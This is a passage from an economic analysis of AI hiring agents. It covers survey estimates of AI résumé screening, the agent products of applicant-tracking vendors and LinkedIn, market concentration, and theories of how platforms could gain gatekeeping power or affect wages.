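Figures from the résumé industry also differ. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites figures from TopResume, a résumé-writing service, showing that more than 60% of companies use AI somewhere in recruiting but only about 20% use it to screen résumés. Resume Genius, which also serves jobseekers, reports a figure of 58% for screening résumés and applications.

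| Source | Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | HR professionals on its panel | HR uses AI in recruiting | 27% |
| Stephany and colleagues | People who hire, mostly UK and US | Uses AI for HR at least weekly | 36% |
| Stephany and colleagues | The same people | Uses AI for HR at all | 73% |
| MyPerfectResume | US HR employees | Employer uses AI in hiring decisions | 73% |
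| Hirevue | Hiring managers worldwide | HR team uses AI at least weekly | 77% |
| Kalff and Simbeck | HR managers in Germany | Department uses any AI tool | just under 80% |

The claim that over 90% of US employers use AI to filter or rank applicants probably goes back to a 2021 Harvard Business School report, in which more than 90% of employers said they used recruitment software for this purpose. That finding was about software in general, not AI. The claim looks implausible for AI because 20% of Stephany and colleagues' respondents said their organisation did not use an ATS to screen candidates at all, and only 12% said it used one for all screening tasks. Some respondents were line managers who may not know what happens before applications reach them, so the true rate of ATS use could be higher.

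Surveys can easily count an ordinary filter in an applicant tracking system (ATS) as AI. Suppose an applicant for a payroll job ticks "no" to a question about the right to work, and the ATS immediately sends a rejection email. The ATS is applying a fixed rule, not machine learning. But Mike Bradshaw of Pinpoint, an HR software company, told SHRM that recruiters use AI to automate tasks such as rejection emails triggered by location or experience, and that AI which makes independent, nuanced hiring decisions remains the exception. A recruiter who thinks of the email in the same way will tell a pollster that AI rejects candidates.

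Scores cause the same confusion. Stephany and colleagues gave "automated candidate scoring in your ATS" as an example of an AI tool. One ATS may score candidates with a trained model, while another adds up points the employer assigned to each answer, such as five for a relevant degree. In both cases the recruiter sees a number next to a name and may be unable to tell how it was produced.

MyPerfectResume may also benefit commercially from the larger figures. It sells a résumé builder with templates that it calls "ATS-friendly", and jobseekers who believe that software reads every application first have more reason to buy it. The company's numbers may still be right, but they are hard to defend because it has not published its survey questions.

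### How often software rejects applicants unseen

MyPerfectResume also asked respondents about automatic rejection, and 65% said that AI rejects some applicants before a person sees them. Of all respondents, 26% said AI rejects up to a quarter of applicants this way, 25% said between a quarter and a half, 11% said between a half and three quarters, and 3% said more than three quarters. If we take the middle of each range, and zero for everyone else, AI would reject about 22% of applicants unseen at the average employer.

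CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey with very different results. Of the hiring managers surveyed, 19% said AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set. Another 32% said AI ranks or recommends candidates but people make all final decisions, and 22% used it only for administration. Only 5% of MyPerfectResume's respondents said AI rejects nobody.

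Both sets of answers are hard to trust, partly because the people answering are badly placed to know. A hiring manager sees only the applicants the software let through. In MyPerfectResume's survey, 47% thought AI might have filtered out somebody they would have advanced, but those who hadn't gone back through the rejected applications were guessing.

The wording can also hide rejections. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the software ranks them and the recruiter reads the top 30. The other 170 are in effect rejected without anyone reading their applications, yet the recruiter can truthfully say that AI only ranks candidates and that people make the decisions. Employers also have a legal reason to prefer this answer, since a rejected applicant may ask who made the decision. So the 65% probably includes many knockout rules that don't use AI, and the 19% probably misses people who were in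 effect rejected because of a low ranking.

If an employer's applicant tracking system records when somebody first opened each application, the employer could count the rejected applications that nobody had opened. This could be more accurate than asking recruiters to remember. The employer would then need to check whether a fixed rule, a score or a low place in the list had kept those applications from being read.

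## Company records: how vendors, job platforms and staffing firms have adopted agents

Surveys of employers miss much of the AI that arrives inside software they already use. The companies selling that software know which customers have switched the AI on, and some publish customer counts, sales figures and product descriptions. They do so to attract customers and investors, so the figures warrant caution. LinkedIn has disclosed the most. Most sellers of applicant tracking systems (ATS) have disclosed less, and some of what they disclosed concerns products that were not yet on general sale.

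### ATS vendors

Apps Run The World's *Worldwide Applicant Tracking Systems Software Market Forecast 2024-2029, $M* (2025) describes the ten vendors with the most applicant tracking revenue. Apps Run The World is a research firm that sells data on business software. Its descriptions date from July 2025 and rely on the vendors' own wording, so they are a better guide to what each vendor was building than to what employers were using. The table covers the eight largest vendors. SAP has bought the eighth, SmartRecruiters.

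| Vendor (rank by 2024 revenue) | What its agents or AI tools do | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| iCIMS (1) | Find candidates; agents for interviews and hiring managers' tasks planned | Own sourcing agent, in early access; bought Apli for high-volume hiring |
| Oracle (2) | Improve job descriptions, rank candidates, route vacancy requests | Built into Oracle Recruiting Cloud |
| Workday (3) | Find and score candidates, including contractors and existing staff | Own agent, plus HiredScore; purchase of Paradox pending |
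| Greenhouse (4) | Screen candidates and schedule interviews | Other companies' AI, connected to Greenhouse |
| UKG (5) | Collect résumés and screen by chatbot | Partners such as CloudApper |
| SAP (6), with SmartRecruiters (8) | Match skills, screen, schedule, write to candidates | Own tools, plus SmartRecruiters' assistant, Winston |
| Employ (7) | Move high-scoring candidates forward; screen by chatbot for small employers | Its own brands, Lever, JazzHR and Jobvite |

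Workday has gone furthest in buying other companies' technology. It acquired HiredScore, whose software scores applicants, and built it into its recruiting product. It also acquired Paradox, which makes Olivia, an assistant that chats with candidates and arranges interviews. Workday therefore supplies the software that scores an applicant, the assistant that talks to the applicant and the system that records the outcome.

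Apps Run The World's *Worldwide Recruiting Software Market Forecast 2024-2029, $M* (2025) reports that Workday's recruiting product processed 173 million applications in the first half of 2024, almost a million a day. They were for 19 million requisitions, which are employers' internal requests to fill a post. The total covers every application that passed through the system, so it does not show how many HiredScore graded. Employers had barely begun to use agents at that time.

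iCIMS, the market leader, was not the first to release an agent. Its sourcing agent was still in early access in July 2025, nine months after LinkedIn started its pilot. Greenhouse and UKG relied mostly on partners for agents, so an employer that uses either may have an agent from a company it knows little about.

Vendors also use the word "agent" loosely. Paycom, the tenth-largest vendor, generates job descriptions from keywords and copies résumé details into candidate profiles, which is ordinary automation. Lever's tool is closer to an agent in that it moves high-scoring candidates to the next stage by itself. This matters to applicants because it is a screening decision, even if a recruiter can reverse it.

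JazzHR sells its screening chatbots to small and medium-sized businesses. A firm of 40 people with no recruitment department can therefore get automated screening with its ATS. McKinsey's survey found that large employers lead in adopting agents, but the availability of these tools to small firms may make that lead smaller in hiring than in other business functions. This is a guess, because neither the vendors nor Apps Run The World publishes how many small employers have turned such tools on.

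### LinkedIn

On 29 April 2026 LinkedIn disclosed that its agentic hiring products were on track for $450 million in sales in the coming year, according to a Reuters story on Allwork.Space, *LinkedIn's AI Recruiters Take Over 'Low-Value' HR Tasks* (2026). This figure is a run rate, which projects current sales over a year, so LinkedIn had not yet received that amount. The company has two main products, one for large businesses and one for small ones.

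The largest ATS vendor, iCIMS, had an estimated 10.7% of a $2.5 billion market in 2024, or about $270 million. Seven months after their general release, LinkedIn's agents were on course for sales well above that. Those sales would equal about a quarter of the 2024 recruiting software revenue that Apps Run The World estimates for Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner.

It is unclear how much of this is extra money. The headline on the Allwork.Space story calls it new revenue, but the story gives only the products' expected sales. If a customer switched from an older LinkedIn subscription to one that includes the agent, LinkedIn could count the whole subscription, although it would have received most of the money anyway.

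Later disclosures give customer numbers but no new sales figures. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that recruiters at over 20,000 companies were using LinkedIn's AI-powered hiring products, and that the number of seats (individual user licences) had risen 140% in a quarter. LinkedIn's *Q1 Earnings & Business Highlights*, from 29 October, reports over 25,000 customers.

If sales had grown in line with seats, the run rate would have passed $1 billion by the summer. That estimate is probably too high, because new seats may come with discounts or free trials, and Microsoft did not give the number of seats at the start of the quarter. The April figure averages $22,500 a year across 20,000 companies. Most of the small businesses in the Chase payment records that paid for AI spent no more than $40 a month on it, or $480 a year. Most of LinkedIn's agent revenue must therefore come from employers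 with recruiters on staff or from recruitment firms, even though LinkedIn also sells a version for small businesses.

When LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2, the second version of its hiring agent, on 1 October 2026, it named five customers: the chipmaker AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security company Palo Alto Networks, the hospital group Ochsner Health and the property site Zillow. All five are large employers, and three are technology hardware or security companies.

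LinkedIn also published several measures of how well the agent works:

- recruiters review 83% fewer profiles to find a qualified match;
- they find interview-quality applicants 33% faster;
- they are four times as likely to contact a candidate the agent found as one found by traditional methods;
- applicants whom the agent rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower.

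These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the last two are weak evidence that the agent chooses well. Recruiters may interview someone because the agent labelled them a "top match", so a poor agent that recruiters trust could produce the same ratio of 2.6 as an accurate one. A better test would hide the ratings from some recruiters, or compare how the people hired perform at work.

The 83% reduction in profiles read affects candidates' access to recruiters as well as the speed of hiring. If a recruiter used to read 100 profiles before finding a match and now reads 17, the agent judges the other 83. The recruiter would have passed over some of those people anyway, but might have noticed someone unusual among them.

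Hiring Assistant 2 has a longer memory of each recruiter's habits and shows applicants' screening answers, work experience and ATS information in one place. Customers who use the agent in English began to get the new functions automatically in November, at no extra charge. An employer that signed up for a search tool in 2025 can thus have a broader screening tool a year later without buying anything new. LinkedIn's *Schneller passende Talente finden* (2026) announced a German version in June, so employers that recruit mainly in German have had less time with the agent than those that recruit in English.

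### Indeed, staffing firms and public employment services

There is less evidence of agents at Indeed. Its parent company, Recruit Holdings, grew fastest among the top ten recruiting-software vendors in 2024, at 38.2%. Indeed's Smart Sourcing product recommends candidates to recruiters, and Apps Run The World also reports that Indeed had automated advertisement placing, résumé parsing and messages to candidates. Each of these automates only one step, so none is an agent.

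Employers can use LinkedIn and Indeed together. Apps Run The World lists Tradesmen International, which supplies construction workers, and Prospect Airport Services as users of both LinkedIn Recruiter and Indeed Smart Sourcing. Tradesmen could still find a construction electrician on Indeed who has no LinkedIn profile. This limits each platform's control over which candidates an employer sees.

Staffing firms mostly buy their technology. Many use Bullhorn, whose software automates candidate searches, messaging and placement tracking. The customers that Apps Run The World lists for Herefish, Bullhorn's automation product, are mostly small recruitment agencies with 30 to 100 staff. They have automated despite their size, probably because finding and messaging candidates is their whole business. The list does not show whether any of them use agents.

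The large outsourcers also use other companies' systems. AMS was an early customer of LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, and Allegis Global Solutions, which has 19,000 staff, appears among the customers of SmartRecruiters, now part of SAP. Outsourcers use agents on behalf of their clients, so an employer may hire with an agent it neither bought nor chose.

Public employment services are the least documented. The Barcelona records end in 2022, before agents were in use. OpenAI, Workday and LinkedIn publicise their corporate customers, but none has named a public employment service as a user of its hiring agents in the announcements described here. This is weak evidence that these services don't use agents, since a commercial platform they use may have added agents in an update.

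At public employers that use Oracle's recruiting software, whether applicants deal with an AI agent may depend on which Oracle contract the employer signed, possibly years before agents existed. In the ATS list, the Canadian city of Red Deer uses Recruiting Cloud, which includes Oracle's agents. Virginia Beach in the US uses Taleo, Oracle's other recruiting product, and Apps Run The World does not mention agents in Taleo.

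### OpenAI's plan for a jobs platform

The companies that make AI models could also become hiring intermediaries. In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans for the OpenAI Jobs Platform. Simo (2025), then its head of applications, wrote in *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* that the platform would use AI to match employers with workers who know how to use AI, with a separate track for local businesses and governments. OpenAI also aimed to certify the AI skills of 10 million Americans by 2030.

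With this combination, OpenAI would define what counts as being skilled in AI, teach and test that skill, and decide which certified people an employer sees. It already supplies the models in many hiring tools, so a jobseeker might study in ChatGPT, earn a certificate there and have an OpenAI model assess their job application.

None of this has happened on any scale. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) still described the platform as upcoming, though it had launched its first courses and added the freelance marketplace Upwork to its partners, which already included Indeed. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Simo told staff in March 2026 that OpenAI was pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. In April, *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) still listed the jobs platform as an active project, due to launch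 by mid-year. Simo has since left the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, and OpenAI does not appear to have opened the platform by early December.

OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users when it was planning this service, but it still sought out Indeed and Upwork, where employers already post work. A large audience of jobseekers does not by itself supply vacancies. The delay may be due more to OpenAI's other priorities than to the difficulty of the task, so it is too early to conclude that an AI company could not do this.

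### How concentrated the market is

The market for HR software is not concentrated by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. S&P Global's *HR technology market forecast* (2026) puts the score at 448, and the US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of sales, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Ten companies with 10% each score 1,000, while one company with 55% and nine with 5% each score 3,250, because squaring gives extra weight to large shares.

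The score of 448 covers a $94 billion market that includes payroll, training and staff surveys as well as recruitment. Figures from Apps Run The World allow a rough estimate for ATS vendors alone. The top ten had 51.1% of 2024 revenue. The leader, iCIMS, had 10.7%, which adds 114 points to the index, and the other nine had 40.4% between them, which adds at least 181. Even if several of the nine were as big as iCIMS, the index for the whole market could not exceed about 540. The ATS market therefore scores between about 300 and 540, which is also low.

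Mergers have not made the market much more concentrated. A merger raises the concentration index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. SAP and SmartRecruiters ranked sixth and eighth, so their merger can have added at most about 67 points. Vendors outside the top ten also grew faster in 2024 (18.1%) than those in it (7.3%).

Which vendor leads the market depends on how the market is defined. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, is not an applicant tracking system (ATS), so it is missing from the ATS figures. Microsoft leads by a long way when the market includes software for finding candidates. Apps Run The World's *Worldwide Talent Acquisition Software Market Forecast 2024-2029, $M* uses the widest definition of recruitment.

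| Market in 2024 | Revenue | Largest vendor's share | Top ten's share | Points from the largest vendor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | $2.5bn | iCIMS, 10.7% | 51.1% | 114 |
| Recruiting software | $5.3bn | Microsoft (LinkedIn), 34.3% | 57.3% | 1,176 |
| Talent acquisition software | $14.5bn | Microsoft (LinkedIn), 27.3% | 50.2% | 745 |

In recruiting software, Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, alone contributes more than twice S&P's score for all HR technology. The second and third largest vendors, Checkr and First Advantage, run background checks and don't help employers find candidates, so LinkedIn's share would be higher without them. The search for candidates is probably the most relevant market to which candidates employers see, but no published index covers it.

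A market can also have a low score, and so look competitive, when one vendor dominates one group of customers. In an invented example, employers spend $100 million on ATS software, $20 million of it by large employers and $80 million by small ones. Vendor A sells only to large employers and earns $12 million of the $20 million they spend. Another 44 vendors have sales of $2 million each, and four of them sell only to large employers. The overall index is 12² + 44 × 2² = 320. Among large employers, vendor A has 60% of sales and the four other vendors have 10% each, so the index is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. A jobseeker who applies mainly to large companies would encounter vendor A's software most of the time.

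Workday may be in something like vendor A's position. It says that most Fortune 500 companies are its customers, although that includes those that buy only its finance or payroll software. Apps Run The World's ATS report lists five customers for each of the ten largest vendors. The median Workday customer listed has about 30,000 staff, compared with about 4,100 for iCIMS and 1,600 for Employ. The publisher chose these customers, and five per vendor is a very small sample. Its recruiting-software list includes two much smaller Workday customers, with 780 and 1,510 staff. The lists are some evidence that Workday's customers are unusually large, but they don't show its share among large employers.

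American firms with at least 250 staff employ over half of all workers, so an applicant tracking system that dominated among large employers would affect many jobs. That would not mean one algorithm judged all those applicants, because employers configure the same system differently.

S&P's analysts see concentration in the software that holds employee records and payroll, where Workday, SAP, Oracle and ADP dominate and changing supplier is expensive. Workday, SAP and Oracle are also among the six largest vendors of applicant tracking systems (ATS). An employer that keeps its staff records with Workday has a practical reason to use Workday's ATS too, and later its agent, because the data are already there. An agent from another company would need permission to connect.

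### Which agents may connect, and what they may read

Vendors are now writing the rules for that permission. Workday's version, the Agent System of Record, is an agent registry, a central list of the agents that work in a customer's systems, with controls over them. It covers Workday's own agents and those of its partners, which connect through the Agent Gateway. If a retailer wants an independent company's agent to read the applications in its Workday system, the agent must connect on terms largely designed by Workday, which sells a competing agent.

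Microsoft also has a registry, Agent 365. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that, two months after release, Agent 365 had registered nearly 40 million agents from tens of thousands of companies. That is an average of several hundred to a couple of thousand agents per company, and presumably few of them are used in hiring. But it suggests how quickly a registry can become the normal place to manage agents. A company may have to decide which registry has final control over an agent that reads applications in Workday and sends emails through Microsoft software.

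Registries benefit employers and possibly applicants. An employer can't supervise agents it doesn't know about, and recruiters in Germany already use AI tools on their own devices against company rules. Microsoft says that agents working through Dynamics 365, its business software, have the same permissions and audit trails as human users. In recruitment, this kind of audit trail could show which agent opened an application and when. Barcelona's employment service had no such record of its analysts' searches. But the employer and the vendor would hold the record, so a rejected applicant would have to get it from them.

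Greenhouse has taken a more open approach. It built its ATS around an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other companies' software can use to read and change the system's data, and it encourages customers to connect outside agents for screening and scheduling. This makes it easier for an employer to replace one agent with another, but it also means more companies may handle the same résumé.

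LinkedIn controls access to its 1.4 billion members' profiles, which an employer cannot easily move elsewhere. Its user agreement forbids people to copy profiles or send messages with unauthorised bots. The scraping that the UK regulator uncovered shows there are good reasons for this rule. The rule also gives LinkedIn's own agent an advantage, because a rival's agent cannot search the same profiles in the same way unless LinkedIn agrees. The policy serves both members' privacy and LinkedIn's commercial interest, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributes to it.

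Hiring Assistant 2 also brings information from the employer's ATS into LinkedIn. LinkedIn says this is more convenient, since almost half of the recruiters it surveyed complain about switching between platforms. If recruiters do most of their work inside LinkedIn, the ATS could become mainly a store of records, and LinkedIn would decide how to order and present applicants. Workday is trying to get recruiters to work mainly in its system instead, by offering its own agents and search.

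Organisations other than the employer named in the advertisement can therefore read an application for the payroll job. The ATS vendor stores it, a partner's agent may screen it, and LinkedIn's agent may show part of it to the recruiter beside the applicant's profile. In the UK, any of these companies that also used the application to improve its own product would be a data controller, not just a processor.

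## Economic theory: when an early lead becomes lasting power

LinkedIn's large customer base and Workday's control over which agents may connect are early leads that may not last once rivals release similar agents. Economic theory offers four ways these leads could persist, each of which depends on an assumption that evidence could disprove. Data from use may improve the product, customers may find it difficult or expensive to leave, employers and workers may gather on the same platform, or one company may control the screen where recruiters make their choices.

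### Data advantage

A data advantage is a lead that grows because serving more users yields data that improve the product. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model this as a contest between an incumbent and an entrant. In each period customers buy from the seller that offers the better combination of quality and price. Quality is the product's value without customer data plus the value added by past customers' data, which grows each time the seller wins, up to a ceiling.

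A seller that wins today therefore has a better product tomorrow, and in the model it goes on winning. But the incumbent does not always win initially, because a seller that expects to learn a lot will sell below cost now to get the data. If the products are otherwise equal, the winner is the seller whose product will gain the most value from data on average over all future periods, with later periods counting for less.

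Suppose an incumbent has learnt all it can from its data, which add 10 to the value of its hiring agent in every period. An entrant has a better algorithm but no data, so learning adds nothing to its agent's value in the first period, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 12 in every period after that. If each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, the entrant's weighted average is 10.8, more than the incumbent's 10, and the entrant wins the market. At 90%, its average is 9.8 and the incumbent keeps the market. To win, the entrant must charge at least 10 less than the incumbent in the first period, so it needs patient investors as well as a better algorithm.

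In *Is knowledge power?* (2021), Hagiu and Wright explain when such a lead is strong. Customer data must add a lot of value and keep adding it as they accumulate. Rivals must have no good substitute for the data and no easy way to copy the improvements. Smart thermostats don't meet these conditions because they learn a household's habits quickly, and Nest, which made the first one, now has serious competitors.

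Old data may also be unsuited to an agent's task. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, whose agent arranged meetings by email. He said that Google had many calendars and emails but no data for this task, because it had no record of people negotiating with an agent. LinkedIn's years of messages between recruiters and candidates may likewise be a poor guide to how candidates respond to an agent. In that case, starting early with agents would be a bigger advantage than having the archive.

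The testable premise is that one employer's data make the product noticeably better for other employers. Researchers can train a hiring model on several employers' records and check whether it improves for each of them. LinkedIn says its agent's memory does not train AI models. If that is true, any data advantage LinkedIn has would have to come from its older recommendation system.

In the basic model, the seller that creates more value wins, so a lasting data advantage is not a market failure. But the winner charges for its improvements, so customers gain nothing from its further learning. In hiring, the customers are employers. The model leaves out rejected applicants, so its finding of no market failure does not cover them.

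Forcing the incumbent to share its data can hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to cut its prices now. In the model, this happens when the entrant's basic product is much better than the incumbent's, but not so much better that the entrant would win anyway.

### Switching costs

An agent can also learn things about one customer that don't help it serve others. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. For example, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant remembers each recruiter's preferences. The more a customer uses an agent like this, the more they lose by switching, because a rival's agent has to learn about them from scratch.

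Suppose that the agent a recruiter already uses saves her three hours a week. A rival's agent would save her two hours a week for the first ten weeks, while it learnt her habits, and four hours a week after that. If she switched, she would lose ten hours over the first ten weeks and recover them over the next ten. An employer that looks only three months ahead would keep the old agent, while one that looks a year ahead would switch. If the recruiter could transfer the old agent's memory to the new one, she would gain from the first week.

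This kind of learning gives a seller no advantage with new customers, because neither agent has data on their habits. Hagiu and Wright also find that the winner earns less from it than from learning that benefits all customers. Customers know that a strong rival would keep prices down later, so the winner has to offer a better deal to keep them. Combining the two kinds of learning protects a seller best.

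Switching costs give vendors power only if employers stay because moving is expensive, rather than because they like the product. Cancellation records could show whether long-standing customers leave less often, but that could also be because they are satisfied. A better test would be to see how many employers left if a vendor or regulator made agents' memories portable. If few did, switching costs were probably not what had kept them.

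### Two-sided network effects

A job platform is worth more to employers when more workers use it, and more to workers when more employers do. If a new platform with better matching opens in a city where everyone uses an old one, an employer that moves alone finds no applicants, and a worker who moves alone finds no vacancies. Everyone would gain by moving together, but each will wait unless they expect the others to move. They will probably expect the others to stay on the platform that is already full.

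Learning from data can create a similar problem. For example, when a product improves while customers are still using it, they have to guess how many others will choose it. In a policy article also called *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that the effects of learning from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

Network effects are much weaker when people use several platforms. Some companies already search both LinkedIn and Indeed. Agents could make this easier by posting a vacancy on five sites at once or keeping a jobseeker's five profiles up to date. A platform's size also stops helping at some point. A dental practice that needs a receptionist benefits from more candidates in its own town, but not from another million elsewhere.

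This argument depends on employers being unable to reach the same candidates by another route. If most people hired through LinkedIn also had profiles on Indeed, or would have applied directly, LinkedIn's network would give it little gatekeeping power. Researchers could check this by surveying recent hires.

### Control of defaults and interfaces

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent is easy to start using and can draw on the platform's private data. But the user cannot take it elsewhere, and the platform may steer its choices.

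Control of this kind could build up as follows:

1. A company owns the screen where recruiters already work.
2. It turns on its own agent there, as LinkedIn did with the new functions of Hiring Assistant 2.
3. It limits what outside agents may read, or slows them down.
4. Recruiters find that the outside agents do worse and stop trying them.
5. The company's agent then decides the order in which candidates appear.

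The company's agent need not be early or better than its rivals' for this to work. iCIMS, the ATS market leader, was slower than LinkedIn with its agent but still owns the interface in which many recruiters work. The advantages of networks and interfaces go to companies that already had that position before agents existed. An early start with agents matters mainly where the agent learns from use.

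Defaults confer power only if recruiters tend to accept them and outside agents do worse because they lack access, rather than because they are worse products. A platform could test the first condition by changing the default for a random half of its recruiters. An employer could test the second by giving two agents the same applications and asking hiring managers to judge the shortlists without knowing which agent produced them.

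### How gatekeeping could lower pay

Most of the companies with these advantages set nobody's wages except their own staff's. Gatekeeping affects pay if it changes how easily workers can go elsewhere. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, written ε. It is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when the firm raises pay by 1% and other firms do not. With an ε of 2, a firm that cut pay by 10% would lose about 20% of its staff. The standard formula for pay is:

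wage = value of the worker's output × ε / (1 + ε)

The "value of the worker's output" is what one more worker adds to the firm's revenue. Take a firm with 100 staff on $20 an hour and an ε of 4. To attract one more person, it must raise pay by 0.25%, or 5 cents an hour. It pays everyone the same rate, so the rise for existing staff adds $5 an hour, and the extra worker costs about $25 in total. The firm stops hiring when another worker would add less than that to revenue. Its staff therefore earn $20 for work worth $25, or 80% of its value. With an ε of 2, the rise is 10 cents, the extra worker costs $30 and pay is 67% of the value of output. A payroll administrator whose work is worth $30 an hour would earn $24 with an ε of 4 and $20 with an ε of 2.

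Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, express the same gap as the percentage by which pay would rise if employers lost their power. The gap looks larger this way because wages are a smaller base than output.

| ε | Pay as a share of the value of output | Rise in pay if employers had no such power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 58% | 71% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
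| 6 | 86% | 17% |

Economists disagree about which values in this table describe real firms. Azar and Marinescu say ε is usually between 2 and 6. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) collected 73 studies in *Monopsony Makes it Big* and found most estimates between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports a median of 1.4 from direct estimates, but after corrections concludes that employers can pay only about 12% less than the value of output, which implies an ε of roughly 7. This much uncertainty would make any effect of hiring agents hard to detect.

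The formula also assumes that the firm freely sets one wage. But a minimum wage can stop a firm from using its power, and some workers can bargain over pay.

Caldwell and colleagues' account of what determines ε shows how gatekeeping could change it. Workers choose from a consideration set, the jobs they know about or have offers for, and in general they respond more strongly to pay when the set includes more employers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the option of not working contributes 0.5 to ε and that each of seven rival employers contributes another 0.5. Then ε is 4, and pay is 80% of the value of output. If four of the seven begin to use a screening agent that rejects this kind of applicant, ε falls to 2 and pay to 67%.

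The employer that gains in this example need not use an agent. It can pay less because its rivals' software has rejected the worker. Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that one person's results at different employers are linked when those employers use the same vendor. But a firm that pays everyone the same rate will lower it only if many of its potential staff have been rejected in this way. The vendor gains from lower pay only if it can charge employers more for its software.

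A screening agent could also raise ε by giving some workers an alternative employer. It might recognise a payroll applicant who wrote "salary administration", read all the applications instead of the first hundred, or write to people who had never heard of the employer.

A jobseeker's agent could likewise raise or lower ε. If it checks every vacancy and lists the best-paid first, a firm that raises its pay gets more attention, and ε rises. If a platform supplies the agent and the agent shows only some jobs, ε may fall. An agent that works well can also lower ε, because someone who has found a job with the right hours and a short commute is less likely to leave for slightly better pay. That worker is better off, even though the employer has more power over their wage.

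The size of the effect depends on why employers have power over pay. A Dallas Fed working paper, whose abstract Jayakumar (2025) reproduces in *Firms' Wage-Setting Power*, traces this power to the difficulty of finding out which matches are worthwhile. If that is right, agents that make it much easier to find out could raise pay considerably. Caldwell and colleagues think differences between jobs, such as hours and location, are probably the main source of employers' power. In that case, employers would keep most of it, whoever controlled the agents.

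### The case that agents weaken intermediaries

Shahidi and colleagues build on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 idea that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices, negotiating and checking that the other side keeps its word. These costs explain much of how firms and markets are organised. Agents may be able to do all these tasks very cheaply. Intermediaries such as LinkedIn and Upwork grew because matching was difficult, so cheap search and negotiation would remove part of their purpose.

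A jobseeker with a capable agent could consider every vacancy instead of a sample. The agent could negotiate with many employers at once, start months earlier and hold out longer, because it costs almost nothing to run. Most people change jobs rarely, so they have less negotiating experience than recruiters, who hire all the time. An agent that drew on millions of past negotiations would reduce that disadvantage. It could also ask about maternity leave without revealing that its user was interested. Advertising and design tricks that influence people might not work on it.

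Cheap agents could also make better matching systems practical. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each employer makes offers to its favourite workers. Each worker provisionally keeps the best offer and declines the others, and the rejected employers approach their next choices. When the offers stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Few labour markets use the method because people cannot rank thousands of jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its user wants.

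All four mechanisms would weaken if most people brought their own agents. Each agent's memory would move with its user, removing one switching cost. The agent could use every platform at once, ignore each platform's defaults and share its user's data with whichever rival offered the best terms. Software is also cheap to copy, so agent suppliers might struggle to charge much.

Shahidi and colleagues do not claim this will happen, and they describe several obstacles. Platforms can slow outside agents down or shut them out. LinkedIn already forbids unauthorised bots, so a jobseeker's agent could not freely search its members or message recruiters there. If agent suppliers need their own AI models, the agent market could become as concentrated as the market for models.

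The history of online shopping is also discouraging. Price differences between sellers persisted, although many economists had expected the internet to remove them by making comparison easy. Some firms made their prices harder to compare. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find something that suits them and care less about the price. In hiring, employers could respond to jobseekers' agents by advertising vague pay ranges or asking for salary expectations first, as some employers in *Essential Work* did.

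Employers may have better negotiating agents than jobseekers. If agents perform better with more computing power, large employers have an advantage because they can afford more of it. A jobseeker's agent also has to work from the lowest salary its user would accept, which the employer would like to find out. Shahidi and colleagues warn that companies could reuse personal data for their own benefit, for example by offering less to someone their software infers is pregnant.

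### Congestion from mass applications

Applications that take little effort help each jobseeker who sends them, but they can leave jobseekers as a group no better off. Suppose that 1,000 people each apply for 10 of 100 similar vacancies. Each employer receives 100 applications, and a recruiter reads them all. Then everyone gets an agent and applies for all 100 vacancies. Each employer now receives 1,000 applications, but the recruiter still has time to read only 100. Each applicant has 10 applications read, just as before. Someone without an agent who still sends 10 can expect recruiters to read only one.

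The employer now also needs software to choose which 100 applications to read, so screening has become more important as applications have become easier to produce. The employer also learns less from each one, because a careful cover letter no longer takes an evening to write and is therefore weaker evidence of interest. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with charges, limits or identity checks. These may well be necessary, but each gives the platform another rule to set. Jobseekers' agents, which were supposed to weaken intermediaries, would therefore make them more useful.

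Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, cites a survey of 500 US jobseekers in which 36% used AI in their search, and one in five of those, or about 7% of all respondents, let it submit applications automatically. Darling (2026), in *The Tinder-ization of the job market*, argues that AI has made hiring miserable for both employers and jobseekers.

Fofanah simulates an extreme version, in which AI systems apply for jobs in order to do the work themselves. The market has 300 people and 25 firms, and each AI system applies to several firms per period, while people submit about one application. When AI costs as much as a human worker, its arrival raises unemployment by 9.2 percentage points. Fofanah attributes this to the number of applications, but limiting AI to one application per period reduces the effect only to 8.5 points. AI applicants in the model also face no search costs and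 accept any wage, and these advantages seem to matter more.

In this simulation, screening changes who gets hired but has little effect on how many people AI displaces, because whenever a firm rejects an AI applicant, another replaces it. The simulation holds wages fixed, so it cannot show what happens to pay. It uses simple rules and no language models, and its numbers are not forecasts.

### Simulated markets of AI agents

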